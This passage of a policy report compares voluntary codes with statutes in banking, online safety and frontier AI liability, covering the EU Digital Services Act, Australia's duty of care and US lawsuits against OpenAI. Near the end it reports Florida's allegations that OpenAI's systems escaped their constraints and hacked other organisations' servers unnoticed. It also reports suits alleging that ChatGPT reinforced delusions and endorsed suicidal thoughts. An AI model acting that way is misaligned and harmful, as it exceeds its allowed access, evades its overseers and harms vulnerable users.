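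The study may have ended too soon to catch a slow effect. Many members joined in 2021, their first targets were for 2030, and ten of the 34 had not yet set targets for individual sectors. The study also covered European banks, while American banks were the first to leave. Even so, it suggests that the departing banks mainly avoided political trouble by leaving. A promise that is easy to keep can still collapse if governments punish companies for making it.

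### A code with personal accountability behind it

The FX Global Code, which covers wholesale currency trading, has lasted better so far. It followed another scandal, in which traders shared confidential client information and tried to manipulate exchange rates. In November 2014, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined five banks £1.1 billion for failing to control these traders. Central banks and firms then wrote the code together and published it in 2017. The code states that it creates no legal obligations, and firms choose whether to sign a statement of commitment.

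British regulators gave the code some weight without making it law. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, senior managers are personally responsible for particular parts of the business. Other rules in the regime require staff to observe "proper standards of market conduct", and the FCA can fine or ban people who break them. The FCA formally recognised the code in 2019, so following it tends to show that someone has met this standard, even in currency trades that financial regulation does not otherwise cover. A manager who ignores the code may have to justify that to a regulator, though ignoring it is not automatically an offence.

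Some dealers use "last look", a short interval in which they can still reject a trade that a client has requested. The code says dealers should not use that interval to trade on what the client has just revealed, so complying means giving up those trades. The wording of this principle became stricter after the first edition, and the code has since been revised twice more without the mass departures that ended the banking alliance.

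The evidence that the code changed conduct is much weaker than the evidence that firms signed it. Supporters can point to more than a thousand signatories, clearer disclosures about practices such as last look, and surveys in which firms describe their own improvements. But any real improvement could also have come from the fines, the new rules on managers, or better surveillance of traders. There has not yet been a period when most large dealers would gain by abandoning the code, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems that they would keep to it under that pressure.

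### Telling weak design from weak law

No single warning sign came before all the failures. The investment bank and LIBOR failures fit a pattern in which firms had more and more to lose from honesty or restraint. Only the banking alliance's failure fits a pattern of rivals leaving, and a fading threat of regulation is at best a plausible explanation for the failure of Australia's banking code. Some governments were threatening companies for joining the alliance, which the usual theory of regulatory threat does not consider.

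Supporters of binding rules tend to blame these failures on a lack of legal force, while defenders of voluntary codes can blame poor design. The two explanations predict different evidence.

| Case | Evidence of weak design | Evidence of too little legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Investment banks | Firms under compulsory versions of the same standard fail too | Supervisors ask a firm to cut its risks, and it refuses or threatens to leave |
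| LIBOR | The rate remains unreliable after regulation | The association detects false estimates but cannot punish them |
| Australian banking code | Better monitoring improves compliance before any promise becomes law | Banks keep enforceable promises better than voluntary ones in the same code |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Members' lending does not change even while membership is easy | Banks with a legal duty to set targets keep them after others drop theirs |

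The evidence on investment banks leans towards weak design as the explanation. Citigroup needed a government rescue in November 2008 even though the Federal Reserve supervised it under compulsory rules. The Inspector General did not describe Bear Stearns refusing to reduce its mortgage holdings, because SEC staff had not demanded that it do so. But staff may have held back because they misjudged the danger or because they saw no point in making demands they could not enforce. Internal messages explaining their reasons would be better evidence than Cox's later account.

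Evidence from the banking alliance supports both explanations. Its members had not changed their lending by 2023, so the promises were probably too loose or too distant to affect loans. Members' threats to leave in 2022 show that the alliance could not hold them to stricter terms. Comparing banks that left with similar banks in countries that require climate plans by law would help show how much legal force adds.

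The FX Global Code may allow the cleanest test, because firms in many countries have signed the same text but only some of their managers answer personally to a regulator for market conduct. Researchers could compare how often dealers reject trades during last look, and whether prices then move against the client, before and after the FCA recognised the code. If conduct improved more at firms under the British regime than at similar signatories elsewhere, personal accountability would be the likely reason. If it improved equally everywhere, the code itself or pressure from clients might explain more of the improvement.

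## Online-safety codes before and after a statute stood behind them

The largest internet companies signed voluntary codes on harmful content and later came under statutes that covered much of the same conduct. Researchers can therefore compare the same company before and after a statute applied, instead of comparing it with companies outside the codes that may have differed from the start. The European Union has two such sequences, on hate speech and disinformation, and Australia has a third. The EU statute is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023.

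### Europe's hate-speech code

In May 2016 the European Commission, the EU's executive, agreed a code on illegal hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* lists the companies that joined later, including Instagram in 2018, TikTok in 2020 and LinkedIn in 2021. Signatories promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove posts that were illegal.

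The Commission checked this about once a year by having outside organisations report posts that they believed broke national hate-speech laws. The organisations noted how quickly each company responded and whether it took the post down. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) describes the seventh round, in which 36 organisations from 21 countries sent 3,634 notices between 28 March and 13 May 2022. About three-quarters went through the tools that any user has, and the rest through channels reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations that a platform recognises as reliable.

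| Results published | Facebook removed | YouTube removed | Twitter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28.3% | 48.5% | 19.1% |
| May 2017 | 66.5% | 66.0% | 37.4% |
| January 2018 | 79.8% | 75.0% | 45.7% |
| February 2019 | 82.4% | 85.4% | 43.5% |
| June 2020 | 87.6% | 79.7% | 35.9% |
| October 2021 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| November 2022 | 69.1% | 90.4% | 45.4% |

Across all the companies, 71 per cent of reported posts were removed in 2020, 62.5 per cent in 2021 and 63.6 per cent in 2022. The share of notices assessed within 24 hours fell further, from 90.4 per cent in 2020 to 64.4 per cent in 2022. The companies still met the code, because they had promised only to assess a majority of notices in that time.

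Facebook's removal rate more than doubled between the first two rounds of monitoring under the voluntary code, while Germany was preparing a national law. In March 2017 the German government proposed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to remove plainly illegal posts, and parliament passed the law that June. The legal threat, rather than the code, may explain much of the increase, though Facebook also had a reputation to repair.

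The later fall is harder for the legal-threat view to explain, because companies did worse as a binding law came closer. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and negotiators settled its terms in April 2022, while the seventh round was under way. But by then, better conduct could not have prevented the Act. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 and the big technology companies' largest job cuts, made after that summer, cannot explain the fall either, because the monitors had already finished.

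Some of the change in removal rates may come from how they were measured. Facebook and Twitter received 73 per cent of the notices in 2022, so sending a larger share to Twitter, which removed less, would have lowered the overall rate even if no company had changed its conduct. Removal rates also depended on the reporting channel, with those for trusted flaggers and ordinary users differing by 25.4 percentage points, up from 13.5 the year before. The reporting organisations were also not always right about the law. Facebook disputed 15.5 per cent of its notices but left up 30.9 per cent of the reported posts, so its objections could account for only about half of the posts it left up.

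In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised code under the DSA, and X (formerly Twitter) signed it. Signatories now promise to assess at least two-thirds of notices from designated monitors within 24 hours. The 2022 average was just below that target. All seven evaluations above predate the DSA's application to these companies, so they show how a voluntary code performed but not what the statute added.

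### How the Act backs a code

The DSA does not turn a code into law, but it requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. These platforms must also undergo independent audits every year. A platform that breaks these duties can be fined up to 6 per cent of its global turnover.

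These duties are broad, and a code can spell out what meeting them involves. Mündges and Park (2024) explain in *But did they really?* that joining a code remains voluntary, but a platform that fails to follow one may face penalties. A platform that refuses to join must still find its own way to reduce the risk. The arrangement resembles that of the FX Global Code, a voluntary text that a regulator can treat as evidence of what good conduct requires. Its weakness is that a company can choose which promises to make.

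### The disinformation code and its audits

Europe's disinformation code began in 2018. Reviewers found it vague, with no measurable objectives and no independent check on what companies claimed. A stronger 2022 version had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, and the largest platforms had to report on them every six months.

Mündges and Park led the first comprehensive independent audit. Their team read 859 pages of reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had published in early 2023 and scored each measure from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Excluding Twitter, the companies averaged 2.0. They gave incomplete answers on 49 per cent of the measures requiring a written account and incomplete figures on 58 per cent of those requiring data. When asked about improving users' media literacy, Instagram described a campaign on privacy settings and screen time. The audit graded the companies'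 reports rather than their conduct, so a careful company that reported poorly would have scored badly.

Twitter scored 1.0, the lowest possible mark, and left parts of its report empty. The Social Science Research Council's *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says* notes that the company had agreed to follow the code before Musk took over. It left in May 2023. The change of owner is the obvious explanation, and it shows that a voluntary promise does little to bind a new owner. The DSA still applied to the company, however, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included keeping an inadequate public record of its advertising and obstructing researchers who wanted its data. The code had also covered advertising records and researchers' access to data.

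A second audit, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), examined reports covering January to June 2024. The DSA already applied to the platforms, but the code had not yet formally come under it. Two reviewers assessed each service on eight commitments, and a survey gathered the views of 91 experts from 25 countries. Of the 32 ratings for the four companies, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft received eight of the low ratings, although Botan and Meyer caution that its services carry less risk.

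These two audits cannot show a trend because they covered different commitments and used different scales. Even the same evidence can yield different grades. A later article, *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026), rated Google's work with fact-checkers "partial" on two commitments for which the 2025 report had given it "high". Botan also surveyed fact-checkers in 21 countries and concluded that platforms' cooperation was more performative than substantive. Fact-checkers rarely learned whether their work had led a platform to label a post or show it to fewer people. Some of the company ratings rest on very few cases, however. Only four of the 50 agreements in the survey were with TikTok, which received the worst marks.

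### Promises dropped on the way into the Act

Before the code came under the DSA in July 2025, each company made a new list of the measures it would accept. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) compares these lists with those of 2022, counting a measure once for each service it covers.

| Company | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
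|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Google | 226 | 155 | −31% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Microsoft | 223 | 106 | −52% |
| All | 855 | 586 | −31% |

Some of the cuts were harmless, such as the 24 measures on political advertising that Google's advertising service and TikTok each dropped because they no longer accepted political advertisements. Excluding those 48, the companies still gave up 27 per cent of their promises. Support for fact-checkers fell most, from 73 measures to 26. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, said that fact-checking was out of proportion to the risks on its platform. Google said that the measures were not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for Search and YouTube to reduce disinformation. TikTok kept some on condition that similar services did the same, so one company's withdrawal can lead to another's.

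One explanation is that legal backing made it riskier for companies to sign commitments they did not intend to keep. Without that backing, a company loses little by breaking a commitment, but with it, the breach can count against the company in a case with a 6 per cent fine. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from a network of European fact-checkers, supports this explanation. EFCSN complained that some of the platforms now officially abandoning commitments had ignored them for years. On this view, the Act left fewer commitments, but those that remained better reflected what platforms intended to do.

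That cannot be the full explanation, because Google dropped every fact-checking measure for Search and YouTube even though the auditors' evidence suggests it was largely keeping those promises. Its work with fact-checkers in the first half of 2024 later earned two "high" ratings. The main alternative explanation is American politics. On 7 January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The Commission published the reduced lists on 22 January. But Meta made the smallest cuts and kept nearly all its fact-checking measures in Europe, though it warned that it might change them.

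Agence Europe, a news agency that covers the EU, called it paradoxical that the platforms retreated on disinformation while accepting the hate-speech code under the same Act. The two decisions came within days of each other, so the difference is easier to explain by the underlying law than by a new president or a round of job cuts. The hate speech the code covers is already illegal in every member state, and platforms have to deal with it whether or not they sign, while most disinformation is lawful. Companies seem to have kept the promises that overlapped with their existing legal duties.

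A longer list of signatories can hide such a retreat. QuotaClimat, a French group concerned with climate information, joined the disinformation code in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*), but its joining did not restore the measures that YouTube had dropped.

Enforcement has so far rested on the Act's own duties, not on breaches of the code as such. This is true of both the fine against X and the Commission's 2026 preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed, which EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports. In September 2025, EFCSN found that platforms were still not fully complying, but the reports it examined covered the second half of 2024, before the code's status changed. It is therefore still unknown whether companies keep their remaining promises better than before.

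### Two kinds of code in Australia

Australia ran a voluntary code and enforceable ones side by side. DIGI, the trade association for large internet companies, launched a voluntary code on misinformation in February 2021, with an independent committee to hear complaints. In November 2023 the committee expelled X from the code. In the weeks before a national referendum, X had removed the tool that let users report political misinformation, and it had not cooperated with the resulting complaint. Expulsion is the remedy Lenox recommended for industry codes, but X's owner did not value membership, so it did the company almost no harm.

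The Online Safety Act 2021 gave eSafety, the regulator, stronger powers, including transparency notices that require a company to explain how it deals with a particular harm. In February 2023 eSafety sent Twitter, later renamed X, a notice about child sexual abuse material. The company left some questions blank, and that October eSafety fined it A$610,500. X fought the penalty in the courts for nearly two years and lost. Its answers to another notice, about online hate, showed that it had cut its trust and safety staff by 30 per cent worldwide and its trust and safety engineers by 80 per cent.

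Within a few months, X under Musk had both ignored the industry committee and been required to answer the regulator or pay a fine. The fine was small for a company of its size, and X hired lawyers to contest it, which is hardly cooperation. But the regulator's notices did produce facts about staffing that no voluntary report had contained, which is good evidence that compulsory disclosure adds to what companies report voluntarily.

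The enforceable codes also bind every company in the relevant part of the industry, whether or not it helped write them, so companies cannot pick and choose as they can in Europe. When industry submitted its first drafts, on material such as child sexual abuse, eSafety rejected two and wrote its own standards. It sent back a third, for search engines, because companies had begun adding generative AI to search after drafting it. Industry produced a stronger version within months. Under a purely voluntary code, the companies would have had to reopen the text themselves.

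Even so, the contrast does not isolate the effect of legal force, because the two kinds of code covered different subjects. Hardly anyone defends child abuse material, while people disagree fiercely about what counts as misinformation. The government also tried to back the misinformation code with a statute, but abandoned the bill in November 2024 when it could not get a Senate majority.

### From codes to a duty of care

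An independent review then concluded that even enforceable codes were not enough. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) summarises its reasoning. The existing Act concentrated on removing harmful material, through binding codes and non-binding general expectations. This brought important protections but did not address designs that spread harm, such as algorithms that promote extreme posts because they hold people's attention. The review also found the process of making codes burdensome and complicated.

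Australia's Parliament passed a digital duty of care on 25 November 2026. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the Senate approved it by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43. The law requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm before it occurs. It takes effect in a year and replaces the existing codes, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The maximum fine is A$109 million or 5 per cent of global turnover, whichever is greater.

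To win the Greens' votes, the government also gave users a right to sue. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) predicts many civil claims as a result. Claimants can enforce the statute without waiting for the regulator, through the kind of private lawsuit that general law relies on. The duty covers harm to users of online services, and the government has proposed separate duties for frontier AI developers.

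The regulator will still be able to make new codes to help companies comply, but the review aimed to avoid "safe harbours", so following a code should not by itself prove that a company has met its duty. That removes a reason for industry to seek a weak code, and it also makes the law less predictable. DIGI welcomed the government's plans to update the Act in 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024) but now complains that businesses cannot tell how to comply.

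Misinformation may still fall outside the law. In its comments on the September draft, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) saw little sign that a duty to keep users safe from harmful content would in practice cover risks to elections or democracy, which are central to the DSA. If UTS is right, the misinformation code that X ignored still has no statute behind it.

### The free-speech objection

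Penalties can lead platforms to remove too much. Suppose a platform thinks a post has a 5 per cent chance of being unlawful. Leaving an unlawful post up would cost it $100 in expected penalties, and removing a lawful one would cost it $2 in lost business. Leaving the post up then costs $5 on average and removing it costs $1.90, so the platform removes a post that it thinks is 95 per cent likely to be lawful. Its calculation leaves out the loss to the person who wrote the post.

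Australian industry groups warned that services might moderate more strictly than intended, and the communications department conceded that this could happen. The law's wording adds to the worry because it covers, for example, material that "glorifies crime", which could describe a good deal of music and film. Critics also fear that officials will use such powers for political ends. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, said that vague definitions and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

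Supporters reply that the newer laws judge a platform's systems rather than fining it for each wrong decision about a post. In the example, the $100 penalty for a single mistake would largely disappear, so the platform would have little reason to remove a doubtful post. The DSA also requires platforms to explain removals, let users appeal, and include harm to free expression in their risk assessments. This reply is weaker for Australia, where UTS doubted that the duty would cover risks to freedom of expression, and the department's main answer to over-moderation was that the regulator would issue guidance.

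Voluntary codes are also open to political pressure. A minister can privately press a company to remove posts, and the company can do so under its own terms of service, which leaves users with no official decision to challenge. Under a statute, users can at least take the regulator to court. Governments may also press companies to moderate less. EU DisinfoLab listed American attacks on efforts to counter disinformation among its main news in November 2026.

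Nobody knows how much lawful speech platforms have removed under either system. The Commission's monitors reported only posts they believed to be illegal, so their results could not show whether lawful posts were also being removed. The risk to lawful speech matters less for duties to test an AI model or keep intruders out of a developer's systems, because those duties do not require anyone to judge what users may say.

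### How far to trust the comparison

Comparing platforms' conduct before and after the statutes gives only weak evidence of whether the statutes improved it. The DSA began to apply to all the largest platforms in the EU at about the same time, so there is no similar group without it to compare them with. The platforms had known since 2020 that it was coming and could have changed their behaviour well before it applied. The yearly hate-speech results stop in 2022, and the methods of the disinformation audits changed just as the law did. Musk's purchase of Twitter, the industry's job cuts and the American election also all happened within the same three years.

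The favourable evidence is also inconclusive. Before the 2024 European elections, platforms complied better with the Commission's guidelines, and some changed their moderation soon after signing the code. But Agence Europe reports that nobody could link these changes directly to the guidelines.

There is even less evidence about harm, because most of the measures count what platforms did. Meta reported removing more than 4.4 million advertisements in the EU in the first half of 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, but only about 170,000 of them for breaking its misinformation policy. A higher figure the next year could reflect better detection or more bad advertisements. Neither figure measures how many people a false claim reached or whether they believed it.

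X's case is more reliable evidence on a narrower point. X left one voluntary code and lost its place in another, but still had to answer to regulators in Europe and Australia. Statutes still applied to the company after it had stopped caring about its promises, and they forced it to disclose information it would otherwise have kept private.

Australia could produce better evidence on conduct, because its duty of care does not take effect until late 2027. Researchers have until then to measure what a random sample of users see on the platforms the new law will affect most and those it will affect least, and they could repeat the measurement a year later.

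## What general law can and cannot enforce

X still had to answer to regulators after it left its voluntary codes, because statutes in Europe and Australia covered it. In a country without an AI statute, a frontier developer that breaks a safety promise answers mainly to the people it has harmed, consumer regulators and its own investors. How careful this makes the developer depends on Shavell's four conditions: knowledge of the risk, ability to pay damages, the chance of a lawsuit, and administrative costs.

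### What liability is worth to a developer

Suppose a precaution costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a $500 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $500 million to society, so the developer should take it. But a developer with $100 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $100 million in expected damages. If victims cannot prove their case in half of such accidents, the saving drops to $50 million.

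Even a developer that could pay the full $500 billion would skip the precaution if half the cases failed for lack of proof, because the precaution would then save it only $250 million in expected damages. Courts can make up for missing proof by awarding more than victims lost, but only while the company can afford the larger award. The table compares the $500 billion accident with a $50 billion one that the same precaution would make one percentage point less likely.

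| Value of the precaution | $50 billion accident | $500 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| To society | $500 million | $500 million |
| To the developer, if victims can always prove their case | $500 million | $100 million |
| To the developer, if they can prove it half the time | $250 million | $50 million |
| The same, if courts double the damages | $500 million | $50 million |

Doubling the damages gives the developer enough reason to prevent the smaller accident, because it can only just afford to pay $100 billion. Doubling them doesn't change its incentive to prevent the larger accident, which would bankrupt it even without the increase.

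A regulator that understands a model less well than its developer may demand useless precautions and overlook good ones, which is a reason to favour liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither tool is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. In the working-paper version of the comparison, Shavell thought that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct limits. Frontier AI might do comparable harm, but officials probably understand frontier models less well now than they understood chemical plants in 1984. Administrative costs matter least here, because a regulator would supervise only a handful of developers.

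### Negligence and industry practice

To decide whether a company took reasonable care, judges often look at what others in its industry do. The leading American case on the limits of that comparison is *The T.J. Hooper*, from 1932. Two tugs had lost barges of coal in a gale off New Jersey. Working radios would have given the crews the weather forecast, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device.

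A voluntary code for frontier AI could therefore affect companies that never signed it. If eight of ten developers test their models for usefulness in cyberattacks, a victim suing one of the other two can cite that testing as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Agreeing on a weak code would not fully protect developers, because a court can find that all of them were careless. But the claimant would have to show that a better precaution was available, and many of the people qualified to testify on that point work for developers.

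A promise may also create a duty. American courts sometimes hold a company responsible for carelessly carrying out a safety task it has taken on, particularly if other people relied on it. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, says the company's duties of care "were assumed voluntarily". But it ties those duties to selling ChatGPT in Florida, not to any particular safety promise, so the case may not settle whether publishing a safety framework creates a duty to follow it.

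In many American states, breaking a safety statute can itself establish negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the eight suits described in one court filing use this theory. A claimant cannot use a voluntary code this way. A statute can therefore strengthen private lawsuits as well as regulators' powers.

Negligence is harder to prove against a developer when a criminal directly caused the harm. Several people have sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, including a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI also argues that chatbots are not liable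 when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. A developer could make similar arguments after a cyberattack or a biological attack, so these suits are among the closest tests so far of how negligence law would treat the misuse of a frontier model.

### Defective products

In a product liability claim, the court looks at whether the product was defective, and the claimant may not have to prove that anyone was careless. But many American states expect her to show that a safer design was feasible. A voluntary standard could help her show this, because the defendant will struggle to argue that the standard was impractical if other developers already follow it.

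Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida left that question open in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her son's suicide, but allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. The parties settled before the court reached the merits (Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*). In the university shooting cases, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, much less a defective one (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

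Claimants can sometimes win in negligence where product liability does not apply. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court had declined to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Negligence may be the only option if a developer's internal model breaks into someone's network, since the developer has not supplied that model to anyone.

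### Misleading customers and investors

Consumer law can penalise a false claim about safety even if nobody gets hurt. A broken promise is not necessarily a false claim, though, because a developer that promises in January to test every model and stops in June may have meant what it said. Under Australian law, a promise is misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for making it. If the developer leaves the promise on its website after testing stops, it is misleading people about what it does now, which is easier to prove.

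Florida's case against OpenAI uses allegedly broken promises in this way. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company falsely represented that ChatGPT was adequately tested for safety. In support, it says that OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to research on controlling advanced AI but provided only 1 to 2 per cent, and that the company evaluated GPT-4o in one week when proper testing needed months. These allegations are unproven, but they show how a promise that had no legal penalty of its own can become evidence in a case that carries one.

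The possible penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The maximum would be $1 million if the court counted a hundred misleading advertisements, but could in theory be $10 billion if it counted a million misled users.

Consumer protection law is better suited to enforcing promises about everyday safety than promises about catastrophes. Florida has to show that OpenAI was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. A parent might choose a chatbot because its maker calls it safe for teenagers, but hardly anyone chooses one because of the threshold its maker set for biological weapons risk.

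Investors are more likely to care about that threshold, because crossing it could delay a product or lead to a disaster. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are already publicly traded. Under the main American anti-fraud rule, shareholders must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to investors, and that they lost money as a result. A company that offers new shares to the public faces a stricter rule, because buyers can sue over a false statement in the offering document without proving intent.

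Vague promises are hard to use in these cases. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive broke the ethics code he had promoted, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the code was aspirational. A safety framework with numbers and deadlines would be harder to dismiss than one in which a developer "aims" to test thoroughly.

Securities law also compensates shareholders for a fall in the share price, rather than the people harmed by a developer's lapse. A developer could owe shareholders billions after a lapse that hurt nobody else. If it had fully described a risk to investors, it could owe them nothing even when that risk led to a disaster.

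### Australia's review of its consumer law

The Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) is Australia's most direct official examination of these questions. Drawing on written submissions and two roundtables, Treasury found that the law's general protections were well adapted to AI products. It suggested clarifying a few definitions, such as whether "goods" covers digital products and who counts as a "manufacturer".

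Several existing rules are strict on businesses. A business can breach the ban on misleading conduct even if it acted honestly and reasonably, so a company cannot excuse a false statement by saying its chatbot made it up. A consumer who wants a refund or repair has to show that the product malfunctioned, but not why. She can usually seek either from the seller without working out which company in the supply chain made the mistake.

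A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered a defect with the knowledge available when it supplied the product. Some respondents to the review feared that AI companies could use this defence whenever a model did something unexpected. Treasury thought that unlikely, because a manufacturer must show more than that it did not know about the defect. A voluntary standard could make the defence even harder to use, because a manufacturer could hardly call a defect undiscoverable if the standard included a test that would have found it.

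A separate defence covers defects that did not exist when the manufacturer supplied the product. This suits a product like a kettle better than software that its maker keeps updating, and Treasury suggested that it might need amending.

Proving a claim for damages is more difficult. The consumer has to show that the malfunction caused her loss, and the evidence may be technical, commercially secret or hard even for experts to interpret. In 2022 the European Commission proposed that courts sometimes presume this link in AI cases, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Treasury saw too little evidence to justify such a change in Australia, but it also cited a 2023 survey, covering products of all kinds, in which 31 per cent of consumers who had acted on a recent problem had not had it resolved.

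Australian consumer law also gives the government some power to act before harm occurs. The responsible minister can order a recall of goods that may injure someone, without finding that the danger is imminent. The minister can also set mandatory safety standards for how companies design and test products. One submission proposed using the standards power to give legal force to the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, the government's ten guardrails. Most of those consulted opposed mandatory standards at that stage, and Treasury found no evidence to support them.

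Australia could use the power to make some voluntary guardrails binding without a new Act. But it covers only consumer goods and closely related services, such as installation and repair, and the line between goods and services is unclear for AI. It would not cover unreleased models.

Treasury left its findings for federal, state and territory governments to consider. The review is good evidence that someone who buys a faulty AI product in Australia has legal rights. It is much weaker evidence about frontier risks, because it covered businesses and their customers, and many victims of those risks would not be customers.

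### The American cases so far

American claimants have brought many more cases against AI developers, but the leading injury suits have so far produced mainly settlements and early procedural rulings. The largest group is in California. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a judge coordinated twelve suits in February 2026. The claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. The coordination order, the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brings together cases from Los Angeles and San Francisco. Five of the eight cases described in the court filing concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

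One of the best-known cases is *Raine v. OpenAI*, about a 16-year-old who died by suicide. When Mondaq reviewed the litigation, the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed him a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death. According to Florida's complaint, he had used GPT-4o. By June 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, so any ruling will come too late to affect the model he used, which is now several generations old.

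Courts have acted faster when the danger was specific. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in immediate danger. The following week, a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required it to keep a safeguard it had chosen.

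Some suits are brought on behalf of people other than users. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits over a man who killed his mother and then himself. His estate is among the claimants in one, who allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI tried and failed to stop that suit. The executor of his mother's estate brought the other, and a California court later joined it with a dozen other cases against OpenAI. If claims like the mother's succeed, developers will have to consider people who never used their products.

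State governments have gone further. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state cited incidents in which the company's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked into other organisations' servers, sometimes without OpenAI knowing (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

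Such an order would let a court do part of what a licensing law does. But a judge without a regulator's technical staff would have to decide which guardrails were good enough, and the order would bind only OpenAI.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI over unfounded claims of safety. These complaints also cite the unmet pledge on computing power, and Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Nine state courts may now consider many of the same arguments and could reach different answers.

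Alabama opened an investigation in August, after one of the hacking incidents. According to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), the state's subpoena demands documents and data to show whether OpenAI broke consumer law. General law can therefore force a developer to disclose information without a finished lawsuit, although Alabama demanded it only after an incident.

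The largest payment came from copyright, an older branch of law. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case, and a judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025)). A payment that large would matter to any developer. But the authors had two advantages that someone whose bank account is emptied by an AI-assisted thief lacks: American copyright law lets owners of registered works claim a fixed range of damages for each work without proving what they lost, and the authors could identify which books the company had copied.

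### Making developers pay for catastrophes in advance

Some lawyers want to change liability law so that it can deal with larger risks. The American law professor Gabriel Weil has made the fullest proposal. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises his proposal as a combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

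In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil defends strict liability by comparing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which American law already makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Victims would no longer have to identify the test that a developer should have run, but they would still have to show that the developer's model caused the harm. Innes and Sam's pollution study offers only slight evidence that strict liability reduces harm.

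Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to victims and give insurers a reason to inspect developers. In the $500 billion example, even if victims could prove every case, the developer and its insurer would together need to be able to pay $300 billion before the precaution was worth its cost. Insurers are unlikely to offer that much cover, which is why Weil also proposes punitive damages.

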